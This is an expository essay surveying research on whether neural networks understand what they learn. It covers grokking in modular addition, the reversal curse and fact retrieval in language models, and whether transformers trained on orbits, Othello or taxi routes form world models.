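*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) measures a network's complexity by blurring its weights as far as possible without changing its error by more than a set amount, then compressing what is left. In the paper's networks for modular arithmetic, complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the networks generalised. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure stayed complex and never generalised.

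DeMoss and colleagues point out that a look-up table does not compress the training data, because it is as long as the answers it stores. They also warn that small weights don't show that a network is simple, because it can store a lot of detail in fine differences between small numbers. We would expect the fall in complexity if understanding is a kind of compression, as Wilkenfeld suggests.

### Clocks and pizzas

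Different networks can learn to do the same sums in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some added angles, as Nanda and colleagues' network does, and others used a new method. Zhong and colleagues call these two methods the Clock and the Pizza.

A Pizza network also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both make 4, and both midpoints lie towards 2 o'clock. All pairs with the same total have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the total by working out which pair of opposite slices the midpoint is in.

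The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the totals differ. Pizza networks solve this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair opposite on one is not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

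Which method a network learns depends on details of its design, and some networks contain both. Because a Pizza network is less confident about numbers that are nearly opposite, the scores behind a network's final answers reveal which method it uses, though the answers themselves don't.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, an old way of finding a number from several remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows the answer down to an approximate set of candidates, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also argues that the Pizza's disc is a flattened version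 of a shape that both kinds of network use.

This seems right at a fairly abstract level, but two programs can share a strategy and still fail on different inputs when damaged, as the Clock and Pizza networks did. Whether the two networks understand addition in the same way depends on how much detail we use to describe what they do.

Researchers have disagreed about how networks multiply modulo a prime, partly because of the tools they used. These networks had looked much messier inside than networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) removes the mess by ordering the numbers as powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. The network multiplies by adding the exponents on a circle. Earlier researchers had arranged the numbers in their usual order, which hid this pattern.

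### Do language models grok?

Large language models, unlike the small network, train on text that covers thousands of subjects, and they see most of it only once. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) nevertheless looked for grokking in saved versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once the model's error on it became and stayed low. Scores on related test questions in mathematics, programming and other fields often rose only later, and at different times for different groups of data. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many parts, and these routes became more alike for related texts after the error had levelled off.

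"Memorised" means something weaker here than for the addition network. Li, Fan and Zhou note that the model's error on a text can become low before the model has seen that text, in which case the model can't have stored the text.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that Li, Fan and Zhou fine-tuned the models before testing them, so some of the improvement may have come from the fine-tuning. Muckatira and colleagues ran a more controlled test on models with 35 to 130 million weights. The models had to assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence, such as "the sisters sing", than to a slightly different ungrammatical one, such as "the sisters sings". The researchers separated examples whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase had not. In five of the six suitable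 grammatical tests, the models reached 80% on the familiar phrases before they did on the new ones. The lag was larger than random divisions of the same examples would explain.

This resembles grokking, but phrases that occur in the training text probably also tend to contain more common words, which could make them easier to learn. The models may also have seen many other examples of the same rule. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet shown that the numerical findings about grokking apply to training large models. But it cites evidence that internal mechanisms for grammar and recalling facts form before scores on those tasks improve, as the circular method did in the addition network.

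Grokking may not always involve a new method. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transformers on questions that combine two facts, such as who the mother of a certain singer is. On questions like those in the training data, networks that had grokked followed the same internal steps as networks that had not. The researchers think that grokking here consists of connecting stored facts to steps the network has already learned.

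### How much language models memorise

Language models store a great deal, but estimates of how much vary with what they are storing. Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per weight with random strings, and doubling the number of digits used for each weight raised this only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts, and another estimate that a model would need around a trillion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives up to 2 bits per weight for adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers use for fine-tuning, but this may be an underestimate because the training was short.

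Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, which has patterns to learn. The models memorised the text when there was only a small amount of it. Once the text held more information than a model could store, the model memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting new text. They also call this grokking, although it depends on the amount of data rather than the length of training. It also differs from what happened in the addition network, which switched to a rule while it still had plenty of spare capacity.

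In the same experiments, the researchers gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they could complete it exactly. Models trained on very small datasets always could. Models trained on very large ones completed passages from the training set about as often as passages they had never seen, so their successes came from predictable text rather than storage. But Morris and colleagues had removed repeated passages. Ordinary training data contain many repeats, and a model can store those while storing little else.

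### Whether the network understands addition

Beckmann and Queloz regard grokking as an example of finding a principle that unifies many facts, the highest of their three kinds of understanding. The addition network fits this description well. It gives the right answer for sums that were not in its training data, and researchers have shown which mechanism it uses.

But someone who came across the network after training could not tell any of this from its answers alone. A table of all 12,769 sums would give the same answers, and at 6.8 bits per answer it would take about 87,000 bits, which might well fit in the network's weights. Researchers can rule out a table because they know that the training data left out 70% of the answers, and because they have examined the weights. An out-of-distribution test would not help, since the network accepts no sums outside the table.

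The best reason to doubt that the network understands much is that it can only add modulo 113. The modulus is fixed in its design, which has 113 symbols for numbers, and in its angles, which are all multiples of 360° ÷ 113. A person who understands clock arithmetic can go from a twelve-hour clock to a seven-day week and work out that three days after Saturday is Tuesday. The network can't even be given a question that uses a different modulus. Defenders can reply that it understands addition modulo 113 and nothing wider, just as someone can understand one engine and not others. But the answer depends partly on the modulus, so a system that can't take a change of modulus into account has at best a partial grasp of the subject.

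The network cannot explain itself either, since it can output only a number. It would fail every item on Hills's list of abilities that involves following or giving an explanation. It has no language, but researchers have also found nothing in its weights that represents why the method works. In that respect it is like the person who learned the rules of Levesque's Book B by rote, except that those rules also work for longer lists of numbers.

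It is unclear whether the network has learned about addition in particular. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113 gives the same table as adding modulo 112, once the symbols are renamed. A network that receives only arbitrary symbols cannot tell the two operations apart, just as a network trained on lists of Othello moves could not tell discs from lamps.

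## Facts a model can state in one direction only

The addition network could answer sums that were not in its training data because one rule covers all sums. No such rule gives the names of people's mothers, so a language model that can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, must have got the name from its training text and stored it in some form. In 2023, GPT-4 could name her, but it could not name Cruise when researchers asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

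### Whether a language model knows anything

Did GPT-4 know who Cruise's mother was? Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, worked out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would mean for a language model. On these definitions, knowledge is one of the following:

- a true belief that fits with the model's other beliefs, including what follows from it
- a true belief with a justification
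- a basic state of its own, rather than belief plus something extra
- a true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, such as care for the truth
- whatever enables correct predictions.

A model can meet one of the definitions and fail another. Suppose a model outputs the claims that platypuses lay eggs, that platypuses are mammals and that no mammal lays eggs. It correctly predicts what platypuses do, which may be enough for the last definition, but it fails the first because its beliefs contradict one another. The virtue standard is the hardest to apply because it is unclear what it would take for a network to care about the truth. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100 philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions they preferred and whether language models can be said to know things.

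Anyone who applies these definitions to a model must also decide how many ways of asking about a fact the model has to handle before it counts as knowing that fact. Whether GPT-4 knows who Cruise's mother is depends on this decision.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether a model that learns a fact in one order can state it in the other. Outsiders don't know what a commercial model's training text contains, so instead of using real facts, the researchers had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

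Thirty of the facts were always written with the name first, and another thirty with the description first. Each fact appeared in thirty different wordings. A further thirty facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. The researchers then asked the model about the sixty one-way facts in new wordings.

| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
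|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, when given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than the name of another invented person picked at random. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones, and increasing the training set to 40,000 sentences didn't help.

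In the test on real people, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given one of these parents and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. They gave it ten tries at each question because it might otherwise have named a sibling.

The result about parents and children is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing details about individuals, although Llama-1 models without such training also did much better at naming parents than children. The researchers suspect that the training text contains fewer sentences that start with the parent.

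Not every sentence can be reversed. "Daphne is a director" does not imply that a given director is Daphne. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs a relation and its inverse, such as "mother of" and "child of". The invented descriptions avoid this problem because each fits only one person.

### Why the association runs one way

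Next-token training gives a simple reason for the failure. If a text consists of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the model's training error on it is

error = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. For the sentence about Daphne Barrington, this sum includes a term for "Journey" following her name. If training raises the probability of "Journey" from 0.01 to 0.9, that term falls from 4.6 to 0.1 (using natural logarithms). The sum has no term for "Daphne" following the title, so getting better at that would not reduce the error at all.

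Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on the sentence may add the title to what the network stores about Daphne Barrington. Adding her to what the network stores about the title would also make sense, but the training error does not drive that change.

Someone with a list of the thirty names could still find the reverse answer by asking the model about each person and seeing which one it connects with the title. But the model can't run through the list if it has to produce the name immediately.

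A model can reverse a fact when the fact is in its prompt. The researchers showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it a statement in one order and asked for it in the other. They tested four sizes of the model in both directions, and accuracy was 100% in seven of the eight cases and 97% in the other. A transformer can draw on all the earlier text in its prompt as it writes, so it can copy the name from there. If the fact is only in the weights, the model has to recall the name with only the question as a cue.

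So the models seem able to grasp that such statements work both ways. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), which used controlled training data, also reports that the models understood inverse relations. It attributes the failures to a bias towards the order of the training text.

### Remedies, and what they change inside

If a missing training signal causes the problem, supplying it should help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, with names kept in their normal order. These models did far better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which had a different training objective. On a reversal task, GLM reached about 80% accuracy and Llama scored 0%.

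Ordinary training had still not solved the problem in 2026, at least for small models. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on several sets of facts, and it scored close to 0% on reversed questions. They then blanked out parts of the facts. For example, the training text gave "is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" with the name missing, followed by the complete sentence, which the model had to predict, so it had to produce the name after the title.

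This raised the score on invented celebrities to 45.0%. BERT-Large, an older kind of model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides, reached 86.4%. Blanking out other parts of the sentence, but never the name, reduced the scores to 0%.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked at how the successful models stored the facts. A model's internal activity was very different when it was asked about a fact in one direction and then in the other, whereas the activity should have been similar if the model held a single fact that it could read both ways. The researchers also used a simple probe to look for a regular step from each fact to its reverse, like the step in some networks from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman". The probe could not distinguish that step from the step to certain other facts. The researchers conclude that the models had probably stored two separate entries, though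 the probe could have missed a more complicated link.

In that case, the remedy is more like adding a row to the table of falling objects than finding the formula. A model could pass every reversal test this way, and its answers would look the same as those of a model that had grasped the relation.

The same doubt applies to the result that Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. By changing only the training data, they raised a billion-weight model's success rate on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%. They present this as a method that takes few resources and encourages models to learn higher-level rules, but the success rate alone doesn't show that the model learned one.

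The largest models are harder to test because their training text states most well-known facts in both orders. Asking a current model for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son would prove little, since the 2023 paper prints that question with its answer.

### Stored facts that a question cannot reach

A model can also store a fact and be unable to give it when asked a plain question, even one that follows the order of the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. One began "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and ended with her job at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

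The models learned to continue these biographies almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked the same kinds of question about the other half. The models got 9.7% right on average, mostly on questions about the birth date, which always came straight after the name. Neither larger models nor more than 1,000 passes through the biographies solved the problem.

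Average accuracy rose to 96.6% when the training data contained five biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order. Even varying the biographies of only some people made the model better at answering questions about the rest.

Probes suggested why. In a model trained on one biography per person, a probe that read the network's activity just after a person's name could identify the employer only about 2% of the time, but it succeeded almost every time just before the employer's name. The model had apparently tied the employer to all the preceding details, storing something like "the person born on October 2, 1996 who studied at MIT works for Meta". A question that mentioned only Anya supplied too few of those details. In a model trained on varied biographies, the probe could identify nearly all six facts immediately after the name.

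These networks were small and trained on artificial text. However, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same biographies, cites evidence that small models like these store and use facts in much the same way as large ones. If so, a test that only has a model continue a familiar passage can greatly overestimate how many facts it can state when questioned.

### Comparing and combining facts

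A model that can retrieve a fact may still be unable to use it in a further step of reasoning. In a companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li took models that could give almost everyone's birth date and trained them to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. There are only twelve months to sort into two groups. After 10,000 examples, the models were right about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

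Models did worse at comparisons. The researchers gave each of 100 university subjects an arbitrary score for luckiness, then asked which of two people had studied the luckier subject. Models trained with questions about 50,000 people got 53.9% right when they had to answer immediately. When they wrote down the two subjects first, they got 99.6% right, because they could then use the subjects as easily as any other text in the prompt.

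GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023. Allen-Zhu and Li chose celebrities whose birth dates GPT-4 could nearly always give, and asked it which of two was born first, without letting it write out the dates first. It was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% for people born between 1900 and 1910. A model with only approximate information about when each person lived would show the same pattern, because dates within a single decade are closer together.

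*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) examines questions that combine two facts. The researchers taught GPT-4o and three smaller models about invented characters. One character, Russ, is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing, and the combined question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The researchers made 693 such sets of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, which gave the models many examples of the task.

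On the remaining 243, the models could answer both simple questions. They did well on the combined question when they wrote out the middle step, but no better than chance when they had to answer it directly.

The order of the network's layers may explain part of this failure, but not all of it. A transformer passes its input through its layers in sequence, so it has to look up Hay in an earlier layer than her birthplace. If the marriage is stored in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, the model retrieves the name "Hay" too late to look up where she was born. But if that were the only problem, about half of the pairs should be in the right order by chance, and the models should get at least half of the questions right. The model also failed when Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages into earlier layers and the birthplaces into later ones.

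The models could, however, combine two new facts if both had appeared in the same training document or prompt. They could also often combine a new fact with one from their original training. For example, after learning that the favourite programming language of Kevin, an invented person, was Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. This agrees with the experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, since all three places are common in ordinary text.

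Balesni and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from either kind of result. A model may answer a question about real people correctly because its training text contained the combined answer. It may fail on questions about invented people because it learned about them in an artificial way. Most leading models now write out steps before they answer, which often avoids the difficulty but doesn't show what they can do without those steps.

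### Documents that show how

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found evidence that language models do more than look things up when they do simple mathematics, although the failures above might suggest otherwise. They gave two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, and estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced the answers. They used a mathematical approximation because removing each document in turn, retraining the model and measuring the change would have taken far too long.

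For factual questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, it appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, even though intermediate results spread across separate documents also counted. For (7 − 4) × 7, one document containing 7 − 4 = 3 and another containing 3 × 7 = 21 would have been enough. Many of these intermediate results did occur elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but had little influence.

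The documents that influenced answers to mathematics questions tended to show a method. For example, the slope of a line through two points is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). For the larger model, documents that gave this method, as a formula or in code, were among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions. A document that influenced the answer for one pair of points usually had a similar influence for other pairs. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next.

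Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it that did contain the answers. The researchers think this is unlikely for such easy arithmetic. They also left out the fine-tuning data, and chose types of problems the models could already solve at least 80% of the time.

A method for finding slopes appears in many texts with different numbers, and a model that learns it can use it on all of them. A fact about one person's mother doesn't help with anyone else's. This difference helps to explain why a model may be able to state a fact in only one direction. Still, a model can learn a method without learning why it works.

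### Knowledge, access or understanding

People also find it harder to recall things backwards. Berglund and colleagues mention that reciting the alphabet in reverse is slower, and psychologists have found the same for other memorised sequences. Many people have to start at L or M and run forwards to find the letter before Q, but we would still say they know the alphabet.

GPT-4 had a more extreme version of this difficulty with *Pride and Prejudice*. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave it a sentence from the novel, it could supply the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. With the Bible, it could find the previous verse by writing down the current verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. The previous verse was therefore already stored in its weights, but it needed an intermediate step to retrieve it. The problem seems to be one of access,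 as it does with the biographies that a model could recite but not answer questions about.

It is less clear that the reversal curse is only a problem of access. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was, and Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure as complete as GPT-3's. People who forget a name usually recognise it when they hear it, but GPT-3 assigned the right name no higher probability than a wrong one.

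Whether GPT-3 knew the facts depends on the definition of knowing. If a correct prediction is enough, GPT-3 knew what Daphne Barrington had directed but not who had directed "A Journey Through Time", even though these are the same fact. If knowing a fact requires believing what follows from it, GPT-3 did not know this fact at all. That standard may be too strict, since people also miss many consequences of what they believe, though they rarely miss one this immediate.

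GPT-3 understood the relation well enough to reverse the same statements when they were in its prompt, but it could recall the facts it had learned in training in only one direction. A person who hears about Daphne Barrington can think about the sentence while learning it, and so connect her with the title in both directions. Ordinary next-token training has no step in which the model works out what else must be true.

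## Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The positions of the planets all follow from one short law, unlike the names of people's mothers. Astronomers learned to predict the planets' positions before anyone knew that law.

Early in the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He also found that T² = a³, where T is the length of the planet's year in Earth years and a is its average distance from the Sun in astronomical units (AU), with the Earth at 1 AU. Mars is at 1.524 AU, so its year should last √(1.524³) = 1.88 Earth years, which matches the observed length.

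Kepler's rules did not explain why planets move like this, and they applied only to orbits. Later in the century, Isaac Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. From this law and his laws of motion he could derive Kepler's ellipses, and he could also explain tides and falling objects. His theory showed that T² = a³ holds only for our Sun. For a star with M times the Sun's mass, T² = a³/M, so a planet 1 AU from a star four times as heavy as the Sun has a year of six months.

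In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that matches Kepler at predicting orbits also learns anything like Newton's law.

### The force laws

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and their star at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, gave each bin its own token, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. The transformer's predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

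The network had never had to output a force, so Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to do so, using 1% of the true forces for the solar system's eight planets as examples. It predicted the rest poorly. A simple method did well with the same number of examples. It had the true masses, positions and velocities, and copied from the two most similar examples.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, using about 9,000 systems, and applied it to others. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five random samples, which they call galaxies. In the results, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's.

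| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Under Newton's law, a planet twice as far from its star is pulled with a quarter of the force. Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance r, so distance would not affect the force. In the formula for Galaxy 4, the force rises and falls repeatedly as the planet moves away. When the researchers ran the same search on predictions based on the true masses and positions, it found Newton's law all five times.

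Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But the table is better evidence that the network does not follow Newton's law than that it follows five other laws. All five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network at different random points, and if its predictions follow no simple law, the search could easily return a different formula each time.

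### The inductive bias probe

A learner that sees only a few examples has to guess the rest, and the kinds of guess it tends to make are its inductive bias. A physicist who saw a few forces would look for a formula involving masses and distances. Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a general test, the inductive bias probe. It tests how a network learns, unlike the probes that read facts off a network's internal activity.

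The test starts from the state of a system, which is everything that matters for what can happen next. In Othello, for example, the state is the position on the board, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same one. The researchers make up many small datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and compare the copies' answers to new inputs. If the network's bias matches the true states, it should treat inputs in the same state alike and inputs in different states differently. The two scores are

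R-IB = E[1(m_D(Xᵢ), m_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) = φ(Xⱼ)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m_D(Xᵢ), m_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) ≠ φ(Xⱼ)]

Here φ(X) is the state that input X leads to, and m_D(X) is the answer that the copy trained on dataset D gives to X. The function 1(·,·) is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over pairs of inputs and over datasets. R-IB is how often inputs in the same state get the same answer, and D-IB is how often inputs in different states get different answers.

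Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line with two positions and can go right, go left or stay. Each dataset labels each position 0 or 1, so there are four possible datasets. Now take a poor network that uses only the last move. It gives any sequence ending in "right" the label for position 2, and any sequence ending in "stay" the label for position 1.

| Moves | True position | Labels 0, 0 | Labels 0, 1 | Labels 1, 0 | Labels 1, 1 |
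|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right, left, stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right, left, right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network gets the bottom row wrong whenever the labels differ. Its answers for the two sequences that lead to position 1 match in all four datasets, but its answers for the two that lead to position 2 match in only two, so R-IB is 6/8 = 0.75. Across the four pairs of sequences that lead to different positions, the answers differ in 4 of 16 cases, so D-IB is 4/16 = 0.25. A perfect network would get an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because the two positions have the same label in half of the datasets. A network that always answered 0 would also get an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0, so the test needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 means no information.

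They applied the test to longer lines, which they call lattices, and to Othello. These are some of their results, including those for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one token at a time.

| Network | Five-position line: R-IB | Five-position line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
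| Transformer trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Both trained networks made legal moves more than 99% of the time. Yet training on Othello games made the transformer worse at telling boards apart. It was most likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. That makes sense, since separating such boards doesn't help a network that only has to predict legal moves.

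Othello training was still useful, though. After the researchers fine-tuned transformers to say which colour had more discs, a transformer trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one without that training. Simple probes can also recover nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT. Perhaps such networks represent the board and can learn to use it for new tasks, but do not use it when they have only the probe's 100 examples.

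### Streets that do not exist

A year before the orbit experiment, Vafa, Chen and colleagues had trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Each route had a starting point, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north" or "south-west". The networks almost always predicted a legal next turn, and one trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

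However, legal moves can be weak evidence. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until all the columns are full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full, even though it has no information about the board.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on the shortest routes scored 0.10 for following this rule, and one trained on random routes scored 0.50.

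They also tried to draw the map implied by the second network's routes. It included streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. A few random errors would not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the map was much closer to the real one.

The researchers also tested detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns cut the success rate of the network trained on the shortest routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The network trained on random routes still succeeded about half the time with 75% of its turns replaced. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa gives a likely reason, using Othello as an example. Random players make all the possible moves, including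 bad ones that champions would avoid.

Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that the network "didn’t really have any kind of conception of Manhattan". In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the network trained on random routes and concluded that it has an accurate map. At 99.6% of the intersections, they could correctly identify the taxi's location from the network's internal activity at least 90% of the time. They also altered this activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct turn for the new intersection.

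Beckmann and colleagues attribute the network's mistakes to interference between intersections, thousands of which it stores in overlapping patterns of activity. When the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in the training data, the signal for its current position weakens and other intersections interfere. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

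So the impossible streets do not show that this network's map is incoherent, though more than a quarter of the detours still failed after the repair. The map is also a result of training on random routes. In the network trained on the shortest routes, only 12.7% of intersections met the same standard, and the original verdict of incoherence may well be right for that network.

### Ellipses or forces

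*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit network's failure to how its designers set it up. One problem was dividing each coordinate's range into 7,000 steps, each with its own token. The steps for 1.00 AU and 1.02 AU are next to each other in space, but at the start of training their tokens are no more alike than any other two, so the network has to learn from the data which tokens represent nearby positions.

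The network learned the tokens' coordinates only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover each token's coordinate with a simple probe, they got an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network without accurate positions cannot work out accurate distances, and the law of gravity depends on distance. In the team's experiments with simple waves, using ten times as many steps required about 14 times as much training data for an equally good map.

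The obvious remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. The 2025 study had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors build up as the network predicts from its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies off into space. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle errors. With the best settings for each method, plain numbers then beat tokens at every size of training set they tried.

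This network still did not learn forces accurately until its context, the number of past positions it receives, was also shortened. Probes were used to look for the force on the planet and for properties of its elliptical orbit, such as length and width.

| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, much as Kepler did. With two, it has too little information for that and has to work out how the planet's path bends:

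next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

For example, suppose a planet moves in a circular orbit at distance 1 from its star, in units where its speed and the force on it are both 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). If it continued in a straight line over the next 0.2 time units, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull moves it inward by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is its actual next position.

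This equation also makes the result in the table less surprising. It can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions, which a simple probe can calculate. Any network that stores its two inputs and predicts the next position accurately therefore comes close to representing the direction and size of the bend. However, the probes also found the strength of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions.

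The star in these simulations always had the same mass, so the network could learn the part of Newton's law that relates force to distance but not the part that relates force to mass. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the 2025 test of fine-tuning the network on forces, so their success and the earlier failure come from different tests.

### Whether fine-tuning erases the physics

That difference may matter a lot. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment with the original tokens and long context. Before fine-tuning, a simple probe predicted the force from the network's activity with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.45 from the raw positions. After fine-tuning on forces, the network's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true forces.

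They argue that fine-tuning had destroyed what it was supposed to measure. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and training on this narrow set made the planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to recover from the network's activity. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of an exploding star, where the original network predicted badly and a probe recovered almost nothing, full fine-tuning still reached a correlation of 0.71.

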